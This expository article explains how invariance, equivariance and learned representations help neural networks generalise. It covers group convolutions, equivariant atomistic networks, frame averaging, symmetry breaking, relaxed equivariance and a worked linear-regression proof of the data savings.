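# Invariance, equivariance and learned representations as sources of generalisation in neural networks

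## What generalisation, representation and symmetry mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the labels in a collection of examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. Those labels are already known, so the network's value lies in generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that it was not trained on. In the standard case, the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that one process produces both. Generalisation is harder when the new inputs come from a different distribution, where a spurious feature, such as a grassy background that appeared with cows in the training photographs, may no longer predict the label.

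Researchers have offered two broad explanations of why networks generalise. One is that a network respects the symmetries of its task, so when the input is shifted or turned, the output changes, or stays fixed, as the task requires. The other is that the numbers a network computes between input and output keep the information that matters for the task and discard the rest. Both explanations address the problem that training data alone cannot determine what a network learns.

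### Many functions fit the same data

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses it to distinguish a classifier's empirical error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, from its true risk, the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Training can measure and reduce only the empirical error, and there are always classifiers that fit the training examples perfectly but disagree about everything else.

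*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) counts the ways a network that labels every training image correctly could label the test images. With C classes and T test images, there are C^T possible labellings, all compatible with the perfect training score. For ten classes and 1,000 test images, that is 10^1000 labellings. Only one is entirely correct, and a labelling chosen at random would get, on average, one in ten test images right.

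Real networks can fit their training data perfectly and still fail on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same network again reached 100% on the training images and scored 85.75% on the test images. A fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, also reached 100% on the training images with the true labels, but scored only 52.39% on the test images, although it had slightly more weights than the Inception network (1.74 million against 1.65 million).

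Both networks had the same data and training score, so these can't explain the 33-point gap between them. One obvious candidate is convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image and which only the Inception network used. But the networks differ in other ways too. Removing only batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, lowers the Inception network's test score by nearly four points. Depth can also matter. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022), a two-layer and an eight-layer network of the same type generalise differently after training on the same dataset.

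Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it comes in two forms. A restriction removes functions from consideration, as when a learner may separate two classes only with a straight line. A preference ranks the functions without removing any. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) writes the second form as a minimisation: among all functions g that give the right answer on every training example, choose the one with the smallest value of some complexity measure c(g). Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most network training, has such a preference even when none is specified. On a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, it converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

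*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* argues, roughly, that networks generalise because they prefer simple functions, in combination with structure in the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a function simple does not explain why it generalises. Classical learning theory connects simplicity with generalisation for whole classes of functions. If a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data the empirical error of each of its members is probably close to its true risk. They argue that no such theorem covers the properties of a single function that newer accounts call "simple", such as small weights or a short description.

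Smoothness is also too weak an assumption. Bronstein and colleagues show that a learner that assumes only that the right answer changes slowly as the input changes would still need examples in most of the 2^d regions into which d input numbers divide the space of inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and 2^3,072 has 925 digits. The learner needs an assumption more specific to the task. One such assumption is that a cat is still a cat after it moves to the left, which can be checked without deciding what "simple" means.

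### From an image to a vector to a label

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The fully connected network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment passes these numbers through three layers, each of which computes 512 new numbers from the ones it receives. The last 512 numbers are a representation of the photograph. The network then computes ten weighted sums of them, one for each class, and picks the class with the largest sum as the label.

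The numbers at the earlier layers are representations too, because the word covers any internal numbers that a network computes from an input. We write φ(x) for a list, or vector, of such numbers computed from the input x.

A representation can permanently lose information. If a network represents two photographs with the same 512 numbers, every later step gives the same result for both, whatever its weights. This is useful when the photographs show the same cat in two positions, but if one shows a cat and the other a dog, the network cannot tell them apart.

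### Groups, actions and orbits

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of a thing unchanged. Mathematicians use groups to state exactly which transformations a network should respect. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) introduces groups with the four turns that leave a square looking the same: 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Doing one turn after another always gives one of the same four, so 90° followed by 180° is 270°. The 0° turn does nothing, and each turn has an inverse that undoes it, as 270° undoes 90° by completing the circle. When three turns are done in sequence, combining the first two and then adding the third gives the same result as combining the last two and adding them to the first. A set of transformations with these properties is a group. The order of these four turns doesn't matter, but order can matter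 in other groups. If mirror flips are included, for example, a flip followed by a turn can differ from the turn followed by the flip.

So far the group is only a rule for combining turns. A group action specifies what each turn does to the members of some set, under two conditions: the 0° turn leaves every member unchanged, and applying h and then g has the same effect as applying the combined turn gh. The same four turns can act on the corners of the square, where a quarter turn moves A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, or on photographs, by rotating the grid of pixels. They can also act on the vectors inside a network, where each turn g usually multiplies a vector by a transformation matrix r(g), with r(gh) = r(g) r(h).

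The orbit of a photograph is the set of all versions of it that the group produces, in this case the four rotated copies. Some pictures have smaller orbits. The orbit of a plain grey square contains only the square itself, and a picture that is unchanged by a half-turn but not by a quarter-turn has an orbit of two. Every picture belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits divide all possible pictures into sets whose members differ only by a rotation.

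### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein write that such a function "collapses the entire orbit to a single value". A classifier that names the object in a photograph should be invariant under shifts.

A function f is equivariant if f(gx) = r(g) f(x). This means that transforming the input by g and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output by the matching matrix r(g). A program that marks which pixels belong to the cat should be equivariant to shifts, since the marked region must move with the cat. Invariance is the special case in which every r(g) is the identity matrix, which leaves the output unchanged.

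A 2 by 2 pixel image is enough to show the difference. Its top row has brightness values 1 and 2, and its bottom row has 3 and 8. The table shows three quantities as the image turns anticlockwise through its orbit. The first is the sum of the pixels. The second is the brightness gradient, a pair whose first number is the right column minus the left column and whose second is the top row minus the bottom row. The third is the value of the top-left pixel.

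| Turn | Top row | Bottom row | Sum | Gradient | Top-left pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 2 | 3, 8 | 14 | (6, −8) | 1 |
| 90° | 2, 8 | 1, 3 | 14 | (8, 6) | 2 |
| 180° | 8, 3 | 2, 1 | 14 | (−6, 8) | 8 |
| 270° | 3, 1 | 8, 2 | 14 | (−8, −6) | 3 |

The sum stays at 14, so it is invariant. Each quarter-turn changes the gradient from (p, q) to (−q, p). This is multiplication by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates an arrow by 90°. The gradient is an arrow pointing towards the bright side of the image, and it is equivariant because it turns with the image by this same rule, whatever the four pixel values are.

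The top-left pixel is neither. It changes, which rules out invariance. For equivariance there would have to be a rule that gives the new value from the old value alone, and there is none. Change the 2 in the original image to a 5, and the top-left pixel still starts at 1 but becomes 5 after the quarter-turn instead of 2. (The four pixel values taken together are equivariant, since a turn only reorders them.)

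Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, explain why equivariance should help with generalisation. If an equivariant network computes the same representation for photographs of two different faces, so that φ(x) = φ(y), then the representations still match when both photographs are rotated by g, because φ(gx) = r(g) φ(x) = r(g) φ(y) = φ(gy). A network that treats two upright faces as the same will therefore do so at every angle in the group, even if its training examples include no rotated photographs.

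In practice, the relation often holds only approximately. *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping* (2018) applies it to heads that turn away from the camera, and adds a correction to the representation of a face in profile to bring it to a standard pose. A profile photograph does not show the far side of the face, so these turns have no exact inverse on photographs and do not meet all four conditions for a group. The paper therefore writes the relation with an "approximately equal" sign.

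### Why equivariant layers come before an invariant output

Even when the final answer should be invariant, making every layer invariant can discard useful information. The 2 by 2 image gives an example. Suppose a layer computes one weighted sum of the four pixels and must be invariant under quarter-turns. Each turn moves every pixel to the next corner, so all four weights must be equal, and the layer can compute only a multiple of the total brightness. It then gives the same output for the image in the table and for a uniform grey one with 3.5 in each corner. Bronstein and colleagues observe that, by the same argument, requiring invariance to shifts of a full-size photograph leaves only the average colour.

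Computing the gradient first avoids this. Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, and it stays 10 after each turn. For the grey image, the length is 0. Following an equivariant step (computing the gradient) with an invariant one (taking its length) gives a number that stays the same when an image is turned but differs between the two images.

The same point applies on a larger scale to faces. Suppose the early layers detect eyes, noses and mouths, but output only whether each part is present somewhere in the picture. Their outputs will be identical for a photograph of a face and for a copy rearranged with the mouth on the forehead and an eye on the chin, so no later layer can distinguish the two. If the early layers instead produce maps of where each part is, a later layer can test whether the eyes are above the nose and the nose is above the mouth. The network can safely discard the position of the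 whole face only after that test.

Most image networks follow this order. The general blueprint set out by Bronstein and colleagues alternates equivariant layers with simple non-linear functions, uses some local averaging to coarsen the map, and ends with one invariant step that pools over all positions. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein add that a stack of invariant layers alone can express strictly fewer functions. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, found something like this order in trained networks. Most layers changed in an easily predictable way when the input changed, and invariance built up with depth.

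Cohen and Welling hold that with invariant features it is impossible to tell whether the features are in the right spatial configuration. The results in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (Karella, Allen and colleagues, 2026) suggest a narrower requirement, that early layers must preserve the arrangement of the parts but often need not preserve the orientation of each part. The layers in that paper keep the map of locations. At each location they record the strengths of several local patterns and the angles between them, and discard only the direction in which the whole patch faces. The map still turns when the image turns, so the layers remain equivariant in that respect. Across eight image collections, these networks scored higher than a standard rotation-equivariant design on five, about level on two, and one point lower on galaxy photographs, with fewer weights in every case.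 Karella, Allen and colleagues report that the benefit is greatest where orientation carries no information about the answer.

The choice of group depends on the task. Bronstein and colleagues contrast tissue slides, which a technician may put under the microscope either way up, with road signs, whose meaning can change when they are mirrored. A digit classifier that is invariant under half-turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, however much data it is trained on.

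A symmetry of a task is an exact set of reversible transformations that leave the right answer unchanged or change it in a known way. The abstractions people use, such as "chair" or "debt", are instead short summaries that keep what is relevant to some range of questions, and no group of transformations turns one chair into all the others. Symmetries and abstractions both treat many different inputs as the same for some purpose. A learner that ignores the right differences can apply what it learned from one case to cases it has never seen.

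## Networks with symmetry built in

An architecture can guarantee equivariance whatever values training gives the weights. The usual way to do this is to force certain weights to be equal.

### Convolution as weight sharing

Take a layer that reads a row of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and computes n weighted sums, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ. It has a separate weight for every pair of output and input, n² in all. Now require that shifting the inputs by t places also shifts the outputs by t places, with numbers that leave at one end re-entering at the other. Input j moves to place j + t and output i to place i + t, so the weight between the new places must equal the weight between the old ones. If this holds for every t, the weight can depend only on the difference j − i. Writing it as ψ(j − i) gives

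yᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ ψ(j − i).

A shift-equivariant linear layer is a convolution, in which one filter ψ slides across the input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. For a 32 by 32 image with one brightness value per pixel, a layer with one output per pixel has 1,048,576 free weights without this constraint and 1,024 with it. Most networks use a filter of only 3 by 3 pixels, which reduces the number to nine but relies on the separate assumption that nearby pixels matter most.

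The derivation shows that a shift-equivariant layer of weighted sums must be a convolution. The converse takes three lines, which Cohen and Welling give for images. Write f(y) for the value at position y, and f(y − t) for the image shifted by t. Convolving the shifted image gives, at position x,

Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x)
= Σ_y f(y) ψ(y + t − x)
= Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)).

The second line renames y − t as y, which changes nothing because the sum runs over all positions. The last line is the original output at position x − t, which is that output shifted by t. Photographs have edges, so the relation fails slightly near the border. A non-linear function applied to each number separately also commutes with shifts. A chain of equivariant steps is equivariant, so designers can stack any number of these layers without losing this property.

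### Group convolution for quarter-turns

A convolution does not commute with rotation. If a filter responds to vertical edges and the image is rotated by 90 degrees, the new output is not a rotated copy of the old one. Cohen and Welling show that it is the output the original image would have given with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotated along with the image. So if a layer already contains the filter in all four orientations, rotating the image produces the same responses, rotated with the image and in different channels.

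Their first layer therefore makes four copies of each learned filter, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and sharing the same weights, and slides each copy over the image. This produces four maps per filter, stacked along a new orientation axis. For an image f and filter ψ, the output at g is Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), where g runs over every combination of a shift and one of the four rotations.

The 2 by 2 image with rows (1, 2) and (3, 8) shows this at a single position. The filter computes the right column minus the left. Rotated 90° anticlockwise, it computes the top row minus the bottom row. The copies rotated by 180° and 270° compute the negatives of these two differences.

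| Turn of the image | Filter at 0° | Filter at 90° | Filter at 180° | Filter at 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | −8 | −6 | 8 | 8 |
| 90° | 8 | 6 | −8 | −6 | 8 |
| 180° | −6 | 8 | 6 | −8 | 8 |
| 270° | −8 | −6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Each quarter-turn of the image shifts the four responses one place along the orientation axis, and the last moves to the first place. The layer is therefore equivariant to quarter-turns, and the largest of the four responses is invariant to them.

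From the second layer on, the input also has an orientation axis, so each filter has four slices, one per orientation. To turn a filter, the network turns every slice and moves each one to the next position along that axis. It can then detect parts by their relative orientation, such as a horizontal edge above a vertical one, whichever of the four ways the whole pattern is turned. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum over the orientation axis. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), this step produces a map of the tissue that turns with the image, or an invariant label for the image if the network also pools over positions. Each equivariant layer takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer with four times as many filters.

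Cohen and Welling tested the design in 2016 on randomly rotated handwritten digits, using 10,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer convolutional network misread 5.03% of the test digits. When they replaced each convolution with the quarter-turn version and halved the number of filters, which kept the number of weights about the same, the error fell to 2.28%. The previous best was 3.98%. A third network took the maximum over orientations after every layer instead of only at the end, and its error was 3.21%. The second and third networks both used turned filters and differed mainly in when they discarded the orientation, so the comparison directly supports keeping layers equivariant until the output.

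The digits appear at every angle, but the guarantee covers only four, so the network has to learn the rest from the data. Data augmentation, which means training on rotated copies, also recovers part of the gain without special layers. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) lists an error of 3.50% for an ordinary network trained that way, and reaches 1.62% by adding a better invariant step to Cohen and Welling's network.

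The same layers helped on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are mostly upright. A 44-layer network's error fell from 9.45% to 6.46% when its layers were made equivariant to quarter-turns and mirror flips. The gap was smaller when the training data included flipped and slightly shifted copies, with errors of 5.61% for the ordinary network and 4.94% for the equivariant one. Cohen and Welling conclude that these layers can help even when a task doesn't have the full symmetry. One plausible reason is that edges and textures occur at every angle even when whole objects do not.

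### Features that rotate in three dimensions

Rotations in three dimensions form an infinite group, so a layer cannot hold a separate copy of a filter for each one. It can instead compute features that follow a fixed rule under rotation. A scalar, such as an energy, stays the same. A vector, such as a force, has three components and rotates with the object. Scalars and vectors are tensors of order 0 and 1. A tensor of order l has 2l + 1 components, which a known matrix mixes when the object rotates. A tensor of order 2 has five components and can describe, for instance, how a cluster of atoms is stretched along one axis and flattened along another.

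A layer has to combine such features so that the results also rotate in a known way. A scalar times a vector is a vector. Two vectors a and b give nine products aᵢbⱼ, which regroup into one scalar (the dot product), three numbers that rotate as a vector (the cross product) and five that form a tensor of order 2. In general, features of orders l₁ and l₂ combine into features of every order from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂. The regrouping uses fixed numbers called Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, which are also used in quantum mechanics.

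*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) presents NequIP, a network built on these rules. It predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, which otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. For each atom, a layer processes all neighbours within a cutoff distance. A small learned network converts the distance to each neighbour into weights, and fixed functions called spherical harmonics convert the direction into a scalar, a vector and higher tensors. The layer multiplies these with the neighbour's features by the rule above and sums over the neighbours. The learned part of the filter depends only on distance, which no rotation changes, so training cannot break the equivariance. Finally, the network adds up one scalar per atom to get the energy, and computes the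 forces from how the energy changes as atoms move.

Direction vectors can distinguish arrangements of atoms that distances from a central atom cannot. Suppose an atom has two identical neighbours at distance 1. A layer that uses only these distances gives the same output whether the neighbours sit on opposite sides of the atom or at a right angle. A layer that sums the direction vectors gives a vector of length 0 in the first case and √2 in the second.

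Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 structures of liquid water and ice, and compared it with an earlier network, DeepMD, trained on 133,500. NequIP's force errors were less than half of DeepMD's for the liquid and all three kinds of ice, but its energy errors were larger, by a factor of 1.7 for the liquid and up to 16 for ice. When they gave energies more weight in training, the energy errors on ice fell, but the force errors then exceeded DeepMD's in three of the four cases. The number of structures also understates the amount of training data, since each structure of N atoms supplies 3N force components and one energy. A cell of 83 atoms, the size used in another of their experiments, supplies 250 training targets.

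The two networks differ in more than symmetry, so a cleaner test compares NequIP with a version of itself restricted to scalars. On aspirin, with 1,000 structures for training and validation, the scalar version had a force error of 41.9 milli-electronvolts per ångström. Adding vectors cut it to 12.9, and adding tensors of orders 2 and 3 cut it to 8.5. On water, versions with vectors or higher tensors had lower force errors at every training-set size from 10 to 1,000 structures, and their errors fell faster as data increased. Batzner and colleagues found the same pattern after matching the number of weights. All versions give rotation-invariant energies, so the experiment measures the benefit of equivariant features inside the network beyond that of an invariant output.

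### Reordering the parts of an input

The atoms in a molecule have no natural order, but a computer has to list them in some order. The relevant group consists of all n! ways to reorder n atoms. A prediction about the whole molecule should be invariant under reordering, and the predictions for individual atoms should be equivariant, so that each prediction stays with its atom when the list is reordered.

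A graph network computes each node's new features from its old ones and a sum over its neighbours, using the same function and weights at every node. Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, relabelling the nodes only relabels the outputs.

The attention layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works the same way if every item can attend to every other. The output for item i is Σⱼ a(xᵢ, xⱼ) v(xⱼ), where v is a learned function and the weights a depend on how well items i and j match and sum to 1 over j. The formula doesn't depend on the items' positions in the list. Without information about position, such a transformer would compute the same vector for "bites" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers therefore deliberately break the symmetry by adding a position code to each word, a vector that differs from one position to another.

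### Leaving the inner network free

Each design so far needs special layers for its group. Two other methods keep an ordinary network φ and add the symmetry outside it.

Group averaging runs φ on every transformed copy of the input and averages the answers:

ψ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ φ(g⁻¹x),

where |G| is the number of transformations g in the group. Transforming x first only changes the order in which the same copies appear, so the average stays the same. The top-left pixel of the 2 by 2 image is not invariant by itself, but its average over the four turns is (1 + 2 + 8 + 3)/4 = 3.5 from whichever turn one starts. For an equivariant output, the method turns each answer back before averaging.

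Averaging over all the transformations requires one run of φ for each. Four runs are practical, but ten points have 3,628,800 orderings, and there are infinitely many rotations. Averaging over a random sample takes less computation but no longer guarantees exact symmetry.

Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, showed that averaging a network φ over a few well-chosen transformations is enough to make it invariant. They call the chosen set a frame, F(x), and require it to transform with the input, so that F(gx) = gF(x). Every member of F(gx) then has the form gh with h in F(x), and φ((gh)⁻¹gx) = φ(h⁻¹x), so the average for gx has the same terms as the average for x. For a cloud of points in three dimensions, they centre the cloud and find its principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which the points spread most and least.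 Each of the three axes can point either way, which gives eight transformations and eight runs of the network. The method fails when the points spread equally along two axes, as the corners of a cube do, because the principal axes are then not uniquely defined.

The other method, canonicalisation, uses a single transformation. A function c(x) finds the pose of the input. The program undoes that pose, runs φ on the standardised input and then restores the pose, so the output is c(x) φ(c(x)⁻¹x). This requires one run of φ plus the search for the pose. It also works with existing networks, and *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) puts a learned pose-finder in front of a pretrained image network.

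Using a standard pose can make a smooth function jump. Suppose the standard pose for two points in the plane puts the first point on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is at (0.001, 0) and the second at (1, 0), no rotation is needed. If the first point moves to (−0.001, 0), both points must be rotated by 180°, which sends the second point to (−1, 0). A change of 0.002 in the input has moved the standardised input by 2, and the output of φ may change completely.

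Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no choice of standard pose is continuous for some symmetries. These include rotations of a cloud of at least d points in d dimensions (d at least 2), and reorderings of two or more points in the plane or in space. A continuous choice is easy for other symmetries. One can undo a shift by moving the first point to the origin, and a reordering of plain numbers by sorting them. For reorderings of n points, the only frame that always preserves continuity is the full set of n! orderings, and no finite frame does so for rotations in the plane.

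They fix this by giving the members of a frame unequal weights that change smoothly with the input, so that a pose's weight falls to zero before the pose becomes ambiguous. For ten distinct points in three dimensions, a weighted frame for reorderings needs at most 27 members instead of 3,628,800. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead restores continuity by letting the pose depend on the network as well as on the input. For each class, it searches for the pose that gives the best score. The best pose may jump from one angle to another as the input changes, but the two poses have equal scores at that point, so the score changes continuously. The drawback is that the method has to search over poses for every input.

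### A symmetric input cannot give a less symmetric output

An exactly equivariant network f, whatever its design, can only produce outputs that have at least all the symmetries of the input. If a transformation g leaves the input x unchanged, so that gx = x, then f(x) = f(gx) = r(g) f(x), where r(g) is the corresponding transformation of the output. So r(g) leaves the output unchanged too.

*Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates a limit of equivariant networks by training one to deform a square into a rectangle. If the square has corners at (±1, ±1) and the target is a wide rectangle with corners at (±2, ±1), a quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged but turns the wide rectangle into a tall one. The network's output must keep every symmetry of its input, so it cannot be either rectangle. The best output under squared error is the average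 of the two, which moves the corner (1, 1) halfway between (2, 1) and (1, 2). The result is a larger square with corners at (±1.5, ±1.5), and more training data would not change this.

The problem arises wherever inputs are symmetric. An equivariant graph network always gives identical features to two atoms that occupy equivalent places in a molecule, even if the task is to select one of them. An equivariant generative model that starts from a highly symmetric state cannot reach an asymmetric one. Canonicalisation cannot choose a pose consistently for such inputs either, because a square, for example, looks the same in four poses. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the usual solution, relaxed equivariance, which requires the pose to follow the input only up to the input's own symmetries. The pose-finder may then pick any of the four poses,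 and this arbitrary choice breaks the symmetry.

Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, make that choice random. They require the distribution of outputs, rather than each output, to be equivariant. Given the square, such a model produces the wide rectangle half the time and the tall one the other half. A quarter-turn swaps the two rectangles but leaves the distribution unchanged, and every sample is a proper rectangle.

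Such a model draws a random symmetry-breaking object z and feeds it, with the input x, to a network that is equivariant when both are transformed together: f(gx, gz) = r(g) f(x, z). For the square, z can be an arrow that points right, up, left or down with equal probability. If the network learns to stretch the square along the arrow, a sideways arrow gives the wide rectangle and a vertical one the tall rectangle. The network keeps the usual benefits of equivariance for inputs without symmetries of their own. Lawrence and colleagues report better results on generating graphs, compressing and reconstructing graphs, and modelling lattices of magnetic spins.

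The set of objects used to break symmetry must be chosen carefully. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) illustrates this with an equilateral triangle. The triangle has the same symmetries after a 60° turn, so a rule that depends only on the symmetries would assign the same three arrows to the original and turned triangles. The arrows would point to corners in one triangle and to edges in the other, so the model would treat two copies of the same shape differently. For rotations in the plane, using all six arrows, three pointing to corners and three to edges, removes the mismatch.

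Random sampling is the right remedy when the wide and tall rectangles are equally good answers. If the correct answer is always the wide one, half of the samples are wrong. The task then lacks the symmetry that the designer built in, and the designer has to relax the constraint.

### Relaxing the constraint by a learned amount

A relaxed layer mixes an equivariant part with an unconstrained one, and training determines how much of the second to use. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) gives each of the four rotated copies of a filter its own adjustable multiplier, all equal at the start. When the network was trained to map a square to another square, the multipliers stayed equal throughout training. They became unequal when the target was a rectangle, and all four differed from one another when the target had no symmetry. The multipliers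 can therefore also be used to test which symmetries the data have.

In that design, nothing but the ordinary training signal controls the amount of relaxation. Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, tie it to a measure of the symmetry in the data. Each of their layers computes

β f_eq(x) + α₁ f₁(x) + … + α_K f_K(x),

where f_eq is equivariant and the other terms are unconstrained. During training, a small learned function scores each pair made up of a layer's input and the correct final answer. The method subtracts from this score the average score of the same pair after a few chosen rotations, keeps a running average of the difference, and computes the α values from it. If rotated pairs are as common in the data as the originals, the differences cancel and every α goes to zero. If not, α can stay above zero, but only up to a limit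 proportional to the symmetry gap, which is the average distance one would have to move the data to make them symmetric. The proof assumes that the layer's inputs settle down by the end of training.

The test task was to recognise objects, such as chairs and aeroplanes, from 300 points on their surfaces. With randomly rotated objects, accuracy rose from 68% for the strictly equivariant network to 80%, and the α values converged towards zero, as the theory predicts. The final network was about as equivariant as the strict one, so the gain came from easier training rather than from a less symmetric function. The optimiser could pass through non-equivariant functions to reach a better equivariant one.

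With objects that always stood in the same pose, accuracy rose from 68% to 90%, and some layers stayed non-equivariant. The labels are invariant under rotation, since a chair on its side is still a chair, but the data contained no chairs on their sides. The method measures the symmetry of the data rather than of the labels, so it let the network use the standard pose as a clue. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, warn that a network that stays non-equivariant after training can exploit such quirks of a dataset and become more vulnerable when the distribution changes.

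On harder tasks the gains vary. Relaxation cut the squared error from 33.9 to 22.6 in predicting the motion of a running person, where gravity makes up and down different. It raised the average precision of one strong equivariant model from 75.3% to 76.1% in generating the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, but the model's unconstrained version reached 76.5%. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) found a larger difference in stability. On a simulated robot arm with realistic dynamics, strictly equivariant learners became unstable or collapsed, while a learner that could shift towards an unconstrained part did not.

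Michaeli and colleagues relax equivariance by adding a position code p, multiplied by a strength λ, to the network's input, and reduce λ to zero during training. This keeps the easier training of a relaxed constraint without the extra unconstrained layers, which can be much larger than the equivariant ones. If each of the network's L layers magnifies differences by at most a factor M, the equivariance error is at most 2λM^L‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the length of the code. The error therefore falls to zero with λ, and the finished network is exactly equivariant. Across five architectures, these networks matched or outperformed versions kept strictly equivariant throughout training.

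## Why a correct symmetry lowers the data a network needs

In most of the experiments above, equivariant networks made fewer errors than ordinary ones trained on the same data. The usual explanation is that a network with a built-in symmetry doesn't have to learn it from examples. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The target, meaning the function that gives the right answers, has the symmetry.
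2. The inputs have it too, so a transformed copy of an input is as likely to occur as the original.
3. Part of an unconstrained model's error lies in functions that vanish when averaged over the group.
4. Removing that part cannot make the predictions worse on average.
5. The training algorithm can find the symmetric function that remains.

The claims about the target and the inputs are assumptions about the task, and either can be false. If both are true, removing the non-symmetric part provably cannot increase the expected error. The claim about the training algorithm needs separate support.

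### Splitting a function into two parts

The theorem comes from *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021), which splits any function f into two parts. The symmetric part, f̄, is the group average of f, an invariant function whose value at x is the mean of f(gx) over the group. The anti-symmetric part, f⊥ = f − f̄, averages to zero over every orbit. For example, if the group has only two elements, one that leaves x unchanged and one that replaces x by −x, then f(x) = x² + 0.5x + 0.1 has the symmetric part x² + 0.1 and the anti-symmetric part 0.5x.

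If the inputs have the symmetry, an invariant function times an anti-symmetric one averages to zero. On any one orbit the invariant function is constant and the anti-symmetric one averages to zero, and all members of the orbit are equally likely. Now suppose that the target f* is invariant. The error f* − f equals (f* − f̄) − f⊥, and f* − f̄ is invariant, so squaring the error and averaging over inputs (written E) leaves no cross term:

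E[(f* − f)²] = E[(f* − f̄)²] + E[(f⊥)²].

Replacing f by its average f̄ therefore lowers the expected squared error by exactly E[(f⊥)²]. In the example, suppose the target is x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero with variance 1. The error of f is then 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, and averaging lowers it to 0.01. Averaging does not remove the constant error of 0.1 because a constant is already symmetric.

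The proof does not depend on how f was trained. Elesedy and Zaidi note that it also supports the common practice of averaging a trained network's predictions over randomly transformed copies of each test input. The same result holds for equivariant targets, with the equivariant form of group averaging.

The argument so far does not show that the anti-symmetric part, f⊥, is large. Earlier theory compared upper bounds on the error of symmetric and unconstrained models, but Elesedy and Zaidi point out that these bounds do not rule out that ordinary training finds nearly symmetric functions anyway. Showing a real gain requires calculating how much error f⊥ still contributes after training.

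### The exact gain in linear regression

Elesedy and Zaidi do this calculation for linear models. Suppose the input is ten independent standard normal numbers, and the right answer does not depend on their order. The only linear functions that ignore order are constant multiples of the sum of the ten numbers, so the task has one unknown parameter, while an ordinary linear model has ten weights. The other nine dimensions contain the anti-symmetric functions, whose weights add up to zero.

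An ordinary least-squares fit of d weights to n samples, with label noise of variance σ², has an expected error of σ²d/(n − d − 1) above the unavoidable noise, provided n > d + 1. Here d = 10, and averaging the fitted predictor over all orderings of the inputs replaces each weight by the mean of the ten. This removes σ² × 9/(n − d − 1) of the excess error. With 20 samples and unit noise variance, the excess error falls from 10/9 to 1/9.

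Imposing the symmetry before fitting is even better. If we first add up the ten inputs and then fit a single multiplier to their sum, the same formula with d = 1 gives 1/18.

| Method | Excess error with 20 samples | Samples an ordinary fit would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit of ten weights | 10/9 | 20 |
| Ordinary fit, then averaged | 1/9 | 101 |
| Fit of the one invariant parameter | 1/18 | 191 |

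The saving depends on how many dimensions the symmetry removes, not directly on how many transformations the group contains. Ten numbers have 3,628,800 orderings, but invariance to their order cuts the data requirement only about tenfold. A reflection that flips the sign of one input removes one dimension, and averaging over it lowers the excess error only from 10/9 to 1.

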